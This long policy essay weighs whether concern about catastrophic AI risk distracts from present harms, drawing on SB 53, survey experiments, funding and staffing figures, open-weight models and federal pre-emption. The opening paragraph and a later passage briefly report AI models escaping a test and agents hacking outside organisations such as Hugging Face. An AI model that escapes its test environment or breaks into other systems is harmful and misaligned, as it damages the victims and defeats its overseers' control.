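Within a year, in 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Wiener called that a mistake. The summer draft might not have covered it either, but Wiener's press release had listed major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model as examples of reportable incidents. The later requirement of actual harm tends to exclude an incident in which software breaks into a company and nobody is injured.

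In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Under SB 53, a company can break the law by ignoring its own published commitments, which was not the case in California before. But the complaint came from an outside group, which shows how far the law relies on outsiders to spot possible violations. The legislature deleted the bill's audit requirement, and even those audits would not have begun until 2030.

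Wiener's choice was defensible under the expected-value rule. SB 53 is in force, and a stronger bill would have protected nobody if the governor had vetoed it again. But the calculation depends on the odds of passage, which can change quickly. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, was now asking the state to strengthen it. Some of what Wiener gave up in September 2025 might have been easier to keep a year later. He could not have known that at the time, and a legislature can usually amend a law more easily than it can start again after a veto.

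## Does concern about future catastrophe take attention from present harm?

People who make the distraction claim usually argue that attention to advanced-AI risk reduces attention to present harm. Some people who work on advanced-AI risk make the opposite complaint, that the politics of present harm discredits their cause or uses up effort it needs. Both are claims about cause and effect, so evidence could in principle settle them. In 2023, when the quarrel was loudest, most people on either side asserted their version without offering evidence.

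The claim that concern about future catastrophe takes attention from present harm could be true of lawmakers but false of the public, and treating the two together causes some of the confusion. A legislative committee that spends a day of hearings on engineered pathogens has one day fewer for biased hiring software, but a newspaper reader can start to worry about pathogens without worrying any less about hiring software.

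### The critics' case

Gebru and colleagues first criticized the 2023 pause letter for its language. They argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" may lead readers to hold the software responsible, when responsibility lies with the companies that build it. They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was a little unfair on synthetic media, since the letter proposed watermarks, an idea they had just praised. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that anthropomorphic language may make speculative dangers vivid, but calls for more evidence on whether it shifts attention.

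The Nature editorial of June 2023 blamed doomsday talk for a race between nations. It argued that this race helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. On the dominance of executives, Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

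Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* also warns that people could keep talking about present harm but demand less. It compares AI safety to prison reform, where activists who could not challenge punishment itself ended up checking whether the system processed each person fairly. Campaigners against the extraction of data and labour could likewise be left with only routine audits and evaluations.

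The most developed recent case comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously and reject only a sole focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities. They mainly object to how longtermism ranks problems. They define longtermism as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. Longtermists often compare options by expected value. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives, more than almost any law against discrimination could be credited with.

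Loi and colleagues object that this arithmetic cannot account for rights that nobody may trade away. They grant that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could inform each other, but they think this becomes impossible once people use a method that always puts extinction first. They also object to the probabilities, which come from polling experts about something that has never happened. They suspect that the method favours dangers that are easy to model, though they admit that showing this would take empirical research. Human rights violations could erode democracy and so leave countries unable to cooperate against any existential threat, a path they consider about as plausible as misaligned AI.

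Loi and colleagues have weaker evidence that the method has influenced lawmakers. In 2022 a fellowship from Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that a funder concerned with advanced AI had access to an important office. To show that this access took attention from present harm, Loi and colleagues would also need to name a measure on present harm that the Senate neglected as a result, and they do not.

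The philosopher Huw Price had already answered some of this in a reply to Nature. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The principle doesn't depend on counting future generations, because eight billion people are alive now. It also doesn't require objective frequencies. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100, and nobody had large trials to draw on. Price argues that decision-makers must work with rough expert estimates, since doing nothing is also a decision.

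This answers only part of the AlgorithmWatch paper. Its objection is serious against anyone who multiplies a tiny, guessed probability by a trillion future lives. It has much less force against the specialists in the 2025 Delphi survey. On average, they gave most of the AI risks they rated at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and at those odds the danger to people alive today is reason enough to pay attention.

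Calling a shift of attention a "distraction" is also a judgement. Most people would approve of attention moving from a smaller problem to a larger one, so whether a shift counts as distraction depends on how likely catastrophe is. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current technology. They disagreed about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, but the finding suggests that the dispute is hard to settle by measuring whether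 attention has moved, because people with different forecasts will still disagree about whether it should have.

### Four alleged effects

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction claim as a formal argument, drawing on sources such as the Nature editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and remarks by Timnit Gebru at the digital rights conference RightsCon in June 2023. Gebru treated talk of existential threat as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and is therefore a party to the dispute.

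Their version has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects, on investment, executives, companies and politicians. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harm. The table summarizes their answers.

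| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence that it does | Not established |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and argue for self-regulation | Partly | Their existing power is a likelier cause | It could |
| AI companies frame public debate around future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | To some extent, if they play down present harm |
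| Political leaders focus their bills on future AI | Mostly not | Evidence points the other way | In principle |

Their most convincing argument is about investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, and ChatGPT's success explains this more simply than warnings of extinction do. That success can also explain why the warnings multiplied. They also point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. By that precedent, exaggerating the dangers of AI would be an odd way to avoid regulation, and it might alarm the public into demanding more.

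Swoboda and colleagues have weaker evidence on how companies frame the debate. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. That July OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements kept employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take these cases as signs that companies worry about present embarrassments and try to suppress discussion of every kind of harm. But a company can withdraw an embarrassing product and silence its staff and still prefer to talk about superintelligence when it testifies to legislators.

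The evidence cited about politicians comes from two cases. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses, and in California, Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one meant to prevent catastrophe. In both cases, leaders kept acting on present harms while people were talking about extinction, but we can't tell from this what they would have done without that talk.

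Another problem is that the reconstruction's first premise asserts all four effects together, so it fails if even one is missing. A critic could drop three and argue only that executives get a larger share of the conversation and use it to promote self-regulation. Swoboda and colleagues mainly counter this narrower argument with other explanations for the executives' prominence, which they consider more plausible but do not test.

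They concede that some distraction could occur in practice. Someone worried about present harm might put effort into removing bias and toxic language from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective. Their conclusion that the claims are "largely unsupported" fairly describes what critics had shown by then, but it is weaker evidence that no such distraction happens.

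### The survey experiments

The best evidence on individual opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants were recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender and let no one take part twice.

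Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead paragraphs, one group on the existential threats of AI, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The fourth, a control group, saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The experiments used three main measures, though only the third included them all:

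- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem, or to be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The first measure does not separate whether people think AI could do something from whether they think it probably will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added the other two measures.

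If the distraction claim is true of individuals, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows the estimated effects of the existential headlines, in points on the scale given in the first column. The figures in brackets are P values, adjusted for the number of tests because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some will look significant by chance. The usual threshold is 0.05. A dash means the article gives no estimate.

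| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability, existential risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability, immediate risks (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, immediate risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, immediate risks (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
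| Impact, immediate risks (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Headlines about existential risk made participants think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. In the first experiment, the headlines also made them think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distracting them from it, although this effect faded in the third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and rated the two about equal in impact.

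One estimate fits the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the adjusted P value narrowly missed the significance threshold. In the third experiment, the same measure rose slightly. The 95 percent confidence interval for that result, calculated from the published estimate and its unadjusted P value of 0.45, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a drop as large as the earlier one but not a small drop. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points. The article's title is therefore firmer than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi more cautiously report no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise said only that discussion of long-term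 risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments are also weak evidence about the effects of years of coverage, which is what worried the critics. Participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey. Someone who hears about extinction every week for two years might instead grow used to the subject, or come to think that "AI risk" means extinction.

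The ratings also did not make people choose between concerns, whereas the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues did. Hoes and Gilardi collected some measures closer to a choice, including rankings, support for a petition and, in the second experiment, support for AI policies, but their article concentrates on the three ratings.

The participants were members of the public, but much of the critics' case concerns executives and lawmakers. The article also tests only whether existential warnings reduce concern about immediate harm, not whether headlines about immediate harm reduce concern about extinction.

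### Advocates and lawmakers

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the better-known critics, has since given up the distraction claim at both levels. In May 2023 he co-wrote, with Lazar and others, the essay questioning whether extinction was an urgent priority. They wrote that if signatories of the extinction statement really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. When the Zurich experiments appeared in April 2025, Narayanan publicly admitted that he had been wrong about distraction and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

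Narayanan distinguished distraction of individual opinion, which the experiments had studied, from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He thought neither had happened. He said that since the Biden executive order of October 2023, the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had benefited from each other in many cases, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. His concession carries some weight because it goes against his earlier position, but it is one informed observer's reading of events, and nobody has measured how much each coalition gained or lost.

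In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance, compiled indicators of what had happened to work on present harms after the risk of extinction from AI entered the news that spring. They are the nearest thing to a measurement from that year, and Swoboda and colleagues cite them in support of several points. Search interest in most of the leading critics and their organisations held steady or rose, and the critics gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Grunewald also counted the breadth of the executive order as a good sign.

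Two of his indicators gave the critics some support. In a simple statistical model, greater interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less search interest in copyright. And at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said this was because existing international processes and national policy could best handle bias and misinformation.

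Grunewald called each of these indicators weak on its own. The search model assumes that no unmeasured event drives interest in both subjects at once, which is hard to believe in a year full of AI news. Foundations also take months to approve grants, so decisions announced in August may barely reflect a shift in mood that began in spring. The figures are now mainly of historical use. They make it unlikely that the first wave of discussion about extinction risk caused a collapse in support for work on present harms, but they can't show whether that support would otherwise have grown faster.

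More recently, *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks in all 18 reports published by AI committees in American states with those in the research literature. Discrimination and misrepresentation came up in 61 percent of the reports, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation in 44 percent. About one report in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 percent of the research papers. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, while 48 percent of the papers did.

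The pause letter and the extinction statement did not push discrimination off these committees' agendas, whatever their effect on newspaper coverage. If anything took attention from present harm there, it was probably AI's expected benefits. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks across sectors, and mentioned no risks for agriculture. Eleven of the 18 gave economic growth as one of their reasons for studying AI. However, the reports show only what the committees discussed at one time, and they are not laws.

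In Britain, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee itself was evidently not distracted by them. The article also argues that both sides of the debate overlook the global South.

This evidence does not rule out subtler effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as questions that the Zurich experiments leave open, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The dispute itself may also do harm. Bristow and colleagues observed that the perceived conflict between AI ethics and AI safety affects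 how far people in the field can trust one another and collaborate. If each group believes the other is taking its audience, they will cooperate less, even if both are mistaken.

### The same claim in reverse

People who fear catastrophe have their own versions of the distraction claim, one of which concerns the difficulty of explaining superintelligence. *In my experience, the vast majority of people in AI safety* describes how listeners, including people who work at AI laboratories, tend to picture a more competent version of today's chatbots, when the speaker means a system that could automate science and outmanoeuvre its opponents. Present harms with no link to the core problem of alignment can be "more of a distraction than a help" in explaining this. The complaint does not apply to present harms that illustrate the larger problem. The Medicare break-in, for example, would probably help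 the speaker.

A second version is that the politics around present harms discredits AI safety as a whole. On this account, by spring 2025 the Trump administration and many members of Congress associated the word "safety" with campaigns against bias, so they stopped listening before anyone mentioned loss of control, though many were willing to discuss it once someone explained the difference. A related complaint is that sceptics who hear a list of dangers attack the least convincing one and ignore the rest.

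The third version is that money and talent may be diverted into fixing whatever failure is currently visible, after which developers carry on building more powerful systems. Some who make this argument also think that halting the development of advanced AI would give society more time to deal with bias and job losses, while curing bias would do nothing to prevent extinction. This overstates how much a halt would help with present harms, because halting the training of frontier models would not change the hiring software that employers already use.

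The evidence for any of this is sparse. Advocates who say that "safety" became a toxic word are reporting their own conversations in Washington. Their reports are some evidence, but they already hold the view and don't see the conversations they are left out of. The Trump administration began to dismantle Biden's AI policies after the 2024 election, but as Migineishvili and colleagues recount, it described them as barriers to innovation. That objection applies as much to duties on frontier developers as to civil rights protections.

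Most of the state committee reports mention discrimination, and none mentions AI pursuing its own goals. This could be because present harms crowded out other concerns, or because committee members thought loss of control was improbable or a matter for the federal government. Comparing the reports could help a little. If crowding out were the reason, the reports that discuss discrimination most should be the least likely to mention weapons or mass harm. But so few reports mention either that the comparison could not settle much.

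It would be easy to test whether reading about immediate harms changes individuals' concern about existential risk. The Zurich experiments already included a group that read only about immediate harms, and Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so anyone could compare that group's ratings of existential risk with the control group's. There is no reason to assume that the result would mirror the original finding. News about extinction might remind people of everything else that could go wrong with AI, while news about biased hiring software might make AI seem like an ordinary regulatory problem.

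Studying lawmakers' attention would require a different experiment, in which attention is scarce. Researchers could recruit legislative staff and randomly give each a briefing on present harms, advanced-AI risk, both, or something unrelated. Each would then divide ten hearing slots among a list of subjects, including some unrelated to AI. If the briefing on advanced-AI risk reduced the slots given to present harms, that would support the claim that concern about future catastrophe takes attention from present harm. The opposite result, with the briefing on present harms reducing the slots for advanced-AI risk, would support the reverse claim. Both briefings might instead reduce the slots for subjects such as transport or farming, in which case the two concerns would not be competing with each other.

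The same experiment could test whether the politics of present harms discredits the subject of advanced AI. Some staff would get the advanced-AI briefing under the heading "AI safety" and others under "AI security", with or without a paragraph on discrimination, and the researchers would compare the responses of Republicans and Democrats. Repeating the questions some months later would show whether any effect lasted. Because staff can divide up hypothetical slots more easily than they can give up real ones, the researchers would also want to check committee calendars. They could see whether hearings on catastrophic risk became rarer after a local scandal over a chatbot or a biased hiring tool, compared with states that had no such scandal.

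## When work on one aim helps the other, and when it competes

A lawmaker who cares equally about biased hiring software and engineered pathogens can still write a law that helps address one problem but hinders work on the other. With complementary measures, progress on one aim also advances the other. For example, funding hospitals to fix security flaws in their software protects them from criminals now and from attacks that a more capable AI system might attempt later. Competing measures advance one aim but use up resources for the other or make it harder to reach. Neutral measures, such as testing hiring software for bias or screening orders for synthetic DNA, advance one aim without affecting the other.

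Measures that are otherwise neutral towards each other can compete when resources are limited. Two bills on unrelated subjects compete if a committee has time for only one. Anyone who argues that the two aims support each other therefore has to consider the money, people and votes the measures need, as well as their content.

### Shared causes

Brauner and Chan, who helped draft and collect signatures for the 2023 extinction statement, argued that present and future harms have common root causes. The first is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. They cited software meant to allocate health care according to need. It used past spending to estimate need, and it discriminated against Black patients because less had been spent on their care. The second is competitive pressure combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which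 threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority, in the name of efficiency, relied on AI risk profiles to accuse families of fraud, and its wrongful demands for repayment pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty.

The health care example supports the first cause only loosely. The software predicted spending, as its designers had asked, but spending was a poor measure of illness. They could correct this by choosing a better measure. People who fear loss of control worry about a system that pursues a goal nobody gave it and resists correction, which a better measure of illness would not prevent. Although both problems involve a system that meets its stated target but misses the purpose, solving one does not necessarily solve the other.

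The cause also does not cover misuse. Someone seeking help with a pathogen wants a model that does exactly what they ask, so making models more obedient could increase that danger.

Weak accountability is the better-supported cause. A tax authority has no competitors, so competition can't explain the Dutch case, and more accurate software would still have accused some innocent people. The accused families needed a way to challenge the accusation and an official who had to answer for it. There is a similar gap in accountability, with far more at stake, when an AI company tests a dangerous model in private and nobody outside is entitled to ask about the results.

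When two harms share a cause, a policy helps with both only if it acts on that cause. Of the four interventions that Brauner and Chan proposed, independent audits of how companies develop their systems come closest to doing this. They also proposed that governments monitor large uses of computing power, but this would probably have missed the Dutch risk profiles, which are unlikely to have needed much computing power. Their third proposal was human oversight of critical decisions and a ban on uses such as lethal autonomous weapons. The fourth was to move spending from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its effects on society, which would still leave a choice between safety research and social research. Brauner and Chan conceded that work on the two kinds of harm sometimes differs. They argued for cooperation, which is easier to defend than the idea that one programme could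 address both.

### Rules for present harms as a first step

Three law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), made a second argument for complementarity in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They argued that regulators need oversight at every stage, from design and training to changes made after release, whichever harm concerns them. Once rules for present harms exist, lawmakers can amend them to deal with new threats instead of starting from nothing. Concern about advanced AI can also help efforts to address present harms, because fear of catastrophe can win support from people who would not normally be concerned about discrimination or privacy.

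Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before its release, is a good example of work that can serve both aims. A red team looking for toxic language also learns how easily users can manipulate the model and how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. But judging whether an answer would really help someone make a pathogen takes a biologist, and probably a secure place to work. A law that gives a regulator access to models and the power to specify tests could be a first step toward such testing, because the regulator can bring in a biologist later. A law that only orders companies to test for toxic language gives the regulator neither that access nor that power.

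The argument also depends on lawmakers strengthening early laws over time, but Colorado weakened its own. The state passed an AI Act in 2024 to prevent discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The replacement is therefore a weaker basis for oversight of advanced AI than the 2024 Act was.

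Events in 2026 support the professors' point about political momentum, but only for one of the two aims. After a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, members of Congress wrote bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Tokson and colleagues had expected this kind of screening to develop from rules for present harms, but the bills came from alarm about frontier models. There is little sign so far that this alarm has strengthened any law on discrimination.

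Tokson and colleagues also doubted that work on one kind of AI risk would hinder work on the other. They are right about many measures, but their view is less convincing when two measures need the same scarce resources, when the design of one undermines the other, or when politicians give up one to get the other.

### Money, staff, time and concessions

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2018) asked which resources the two kinds of work could be competing for, and considered media attention, funding and talent. She thought coverage of superintelligence was so poor that she would have been happy for it to stop altogether, which would have left media attention to present harms. Later experiments on public opinion found no consistent sign that the two compete for attention. Whether they compete for funding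 and talent needs a fresh answer, and the list should also include legislative time and negotiating concessions.

Krakovna wrote that much of the funding for advanced AI safety came from donors with a particular interest in it, such as Open Philanthropy and Musk, who would not otherwise have paid for work on present problems. She compared this to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Her reasoning still holds for a donor who cares about only one of the aims, but not for a government agency or a foundation with a fixed sum for "AI and society". In June 2026, members of the US House released a draft bill that would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A director with that budget would have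 to choose between one more test for dangerous capabilities and one more study of bias.

**Specialist staff.** Krakovna expected little competition for researchers because the two fields attract different people. Those who care most about social justice tend to work on algorithmic bias, while those who care most about the distant future tend to work on superintelligence. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, later made a rough comparison of corporate staffing. Microsoft had reported more than 400 people in its "responsible AI" division in 2024, while the group estimated that companies worldwide employed about 125 researchers on alignment and extinction risk. The second figure extrapolates from a 2022 estimate, and the group has an interest in showing that its side is smaller. But if the numbers are even roughly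 right, work on advanced-AI risk had not emptied the companies' fairness and privacy teams.

Competition is more likely inside government. The June draft would have let CAISI hire "critical technical experts" at higher pay, which suggests that normal federal salaries don't attract enough of them. An agency with thirty people who can analyse a frontier model in depth has to decide what they look for, and Britain has moved its national testing institute towards security and away from bias. Some skills serve both aims. Krakovna named interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool it. An expert in either could work on a medical scanner or a frontier model, but would have to divide their time between them.

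**Legislative time.** By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House did pass a bill that week on charging data centres for the full cost of the new power they need, so there was floor time for a subject close to AI. These figures do not show that bills on one aim were holding up bills on the other. All eleven were waiting, and the cause may have been spending bills unrelated to AI.

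Sponsors can save time by putting both aims into one bill. The June draft was 269 pages long and combined audits of frontier developers, penalties for AI-assisted financial crime, and research on job losses. A package like that needs only one vote, but it faces the opponents of every part.

Putting both aims in one legislative package can make them compete, even if their rules have no practical connection, because a sponsor who needs more votes has a limited number of provisions to give up. Scott Wiener gave up audits and other provisions to get California's SB 53 passed, all of them from a bill on frontier models. In a package covering both aims, a sponsor could keep the audits by dropping a rule on hiring software.

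### Open-weight models

With open-weight models, the conflict comes from the measure itself, so more money or time would not remove it. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close accounts. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, retrain it to stop refusing, and run it where the developer can't see. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* notes that nobody can contain such a model after its release, though the think tank rejects a simple choice between "open" and "closed". A government that expects the next generation of models to help people make pathogens has an obvious reason to stop developers from publishing the weights.

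Stopping them would also do harm. A few companies would control access to the most capable systems, and Gebru and colleagues listed the concentration of power among present harms in 2023. A hospital that didn't want to send them patient records would have to use a weaker system. Outside researchers could no longer examine the best models in detail, and people who defend computer networks would lose tools that some attackers would get anyway.

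In this dispute, someone concerned only with present harms could reasonably support or oppose a restriction. A free image generator lets a small charity avoid depending on a large company, but it also lets a harasser make fake nude pictures of a classmate, and no provider can close the harasser's account.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate in computer science at Princeton, argued in detail against restriction in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open weights. They doubt that governments can enforce such policies, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper and criminals can ignore a licence requirement.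 The restrictions would therefore have to become harsher each year to have the same effect.

They also argue that restriction leaves society fragile. When many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if someone steals the weights, a country that relied on keeping them secret has no other defence.

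Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to reduce its likelihood and severity. Against pathogens, this includes controlling access to dangerous materials and laboratory equipment, which works whether an attacker learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook. Another resilience measure they favour is promoting competition through open releases, though they concede that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course is hard once a model's weights are public.

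The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on those weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and the essay puts the gap between the most capable models and those anyone can obtain at a few months at most. It also points out that software tools far better than any unaided human at finding security flaws have been free for years, and that they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested.

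Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments still neglect resilience because it is harder to enact than restrictions on AI companies. Resilience needs a legislature to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies to change what they do. An order restricting AI companies needs only the executive branch, so Narayanan and Kapoor call it "tractable", meaning easy to enact. On their account, restriction would be the less tractable option if judged by how much of the problem it solves, since it gains a few months and its drawbacks grow as enforcement gets harder.

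Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they wrote that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central", and that alignment is only one part of a broader portfolio. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available. Their case for resilience therefore doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, though readers of the 2025 essay sometimes assumed it did.

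The AI Futures Project had replied to the 2025 essay, and most of its reply still applies to the restatement. It said that very few safety groups, perhaps none, want to ban open-source AI while leaving corporate AI alone, and called that position a strawman. It also said that most attempts to regulate AI for safety exempt open-source projects, and it expects corporate systems to become dangerous long before open ones do. In practice, restriction would mean rules for large companies and treaties between countries. The group argues that these would limit both corporate power and the danger of misaligned systems, so on its account they are complementary measures.

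It also questioned whether spreading AI widely makes society better at responding to a shock. After a terrorist attack, for example, a government might find it easier to cut off the attackers' money in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Giving defenders the same AI as attackers also wouldn't help if both systems were misaligned.

The strawman charge is mostly fair, though Tokson and colleagues, who belong to neither group, had listed discouraging open-source development as a possible benefit of regulating present harms. More importantly, the reply depends on how far open models lag behind corporate ones. If corporate systems reach a dangerous level five years before open ones, governments can regulate companies and leave open models alone. If the gap is a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, the exemption postpones the decision by only that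 long, because anyone could then download a model with the same dangerous capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access to a model may help in the short run, and that evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of a restricted model so that they could secure their software. Narayanan and Kapoor call the project important but insufficient. A temporary restriction followed by wider release complements resilience if hospitals and power companies use the delay to fix their systems. If they do nothing, the restriction only postpones an attack.

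The conflict remains when there is no good defence against a capability. If a model could design a pathogen that existing safeguards would miss, delaying its open release by a few months would not leave enough time to develop and distribute new safeguards, and the release could not be undone. The case for a permanent restriction would then be strong, even though it would reduce competition and hinder research.

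### The fight over state AI laws

Politicians can also make two measures compete by trading one for the other. In the United States, the most discussed trade involves pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. States have passed most of the country's AI laws, and many companies would prefer a single national rule.

In this trade, developers accept a federal duty to have their frontier models audited, and in return Congress cancels state AI laws. A legislator who worries mainly about loss of control gets audits that might never have passed alone. But the cancelled laws could include a state's rules on biased hiring software or its protections for chatbot users. Job applicants and chatbot users, who may have had no part in the negotiation, would then lose a law that was in force in exchange for protection against something that may never happen.

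The first big attempt to pre-empt state AI laws offered almost nothing in return. A provision in a budget bill tied federal broadband money to a ten-year pause in enforcing those laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. The Trump administration then tried to proceed without Congress. Broadband Breakfast reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

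In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, had argued the same about the president. No federal statute displaced Colorado's original law. The state weakened the law while it faced a legal challenge, and the people it protected got no federal safety standard in exchange.

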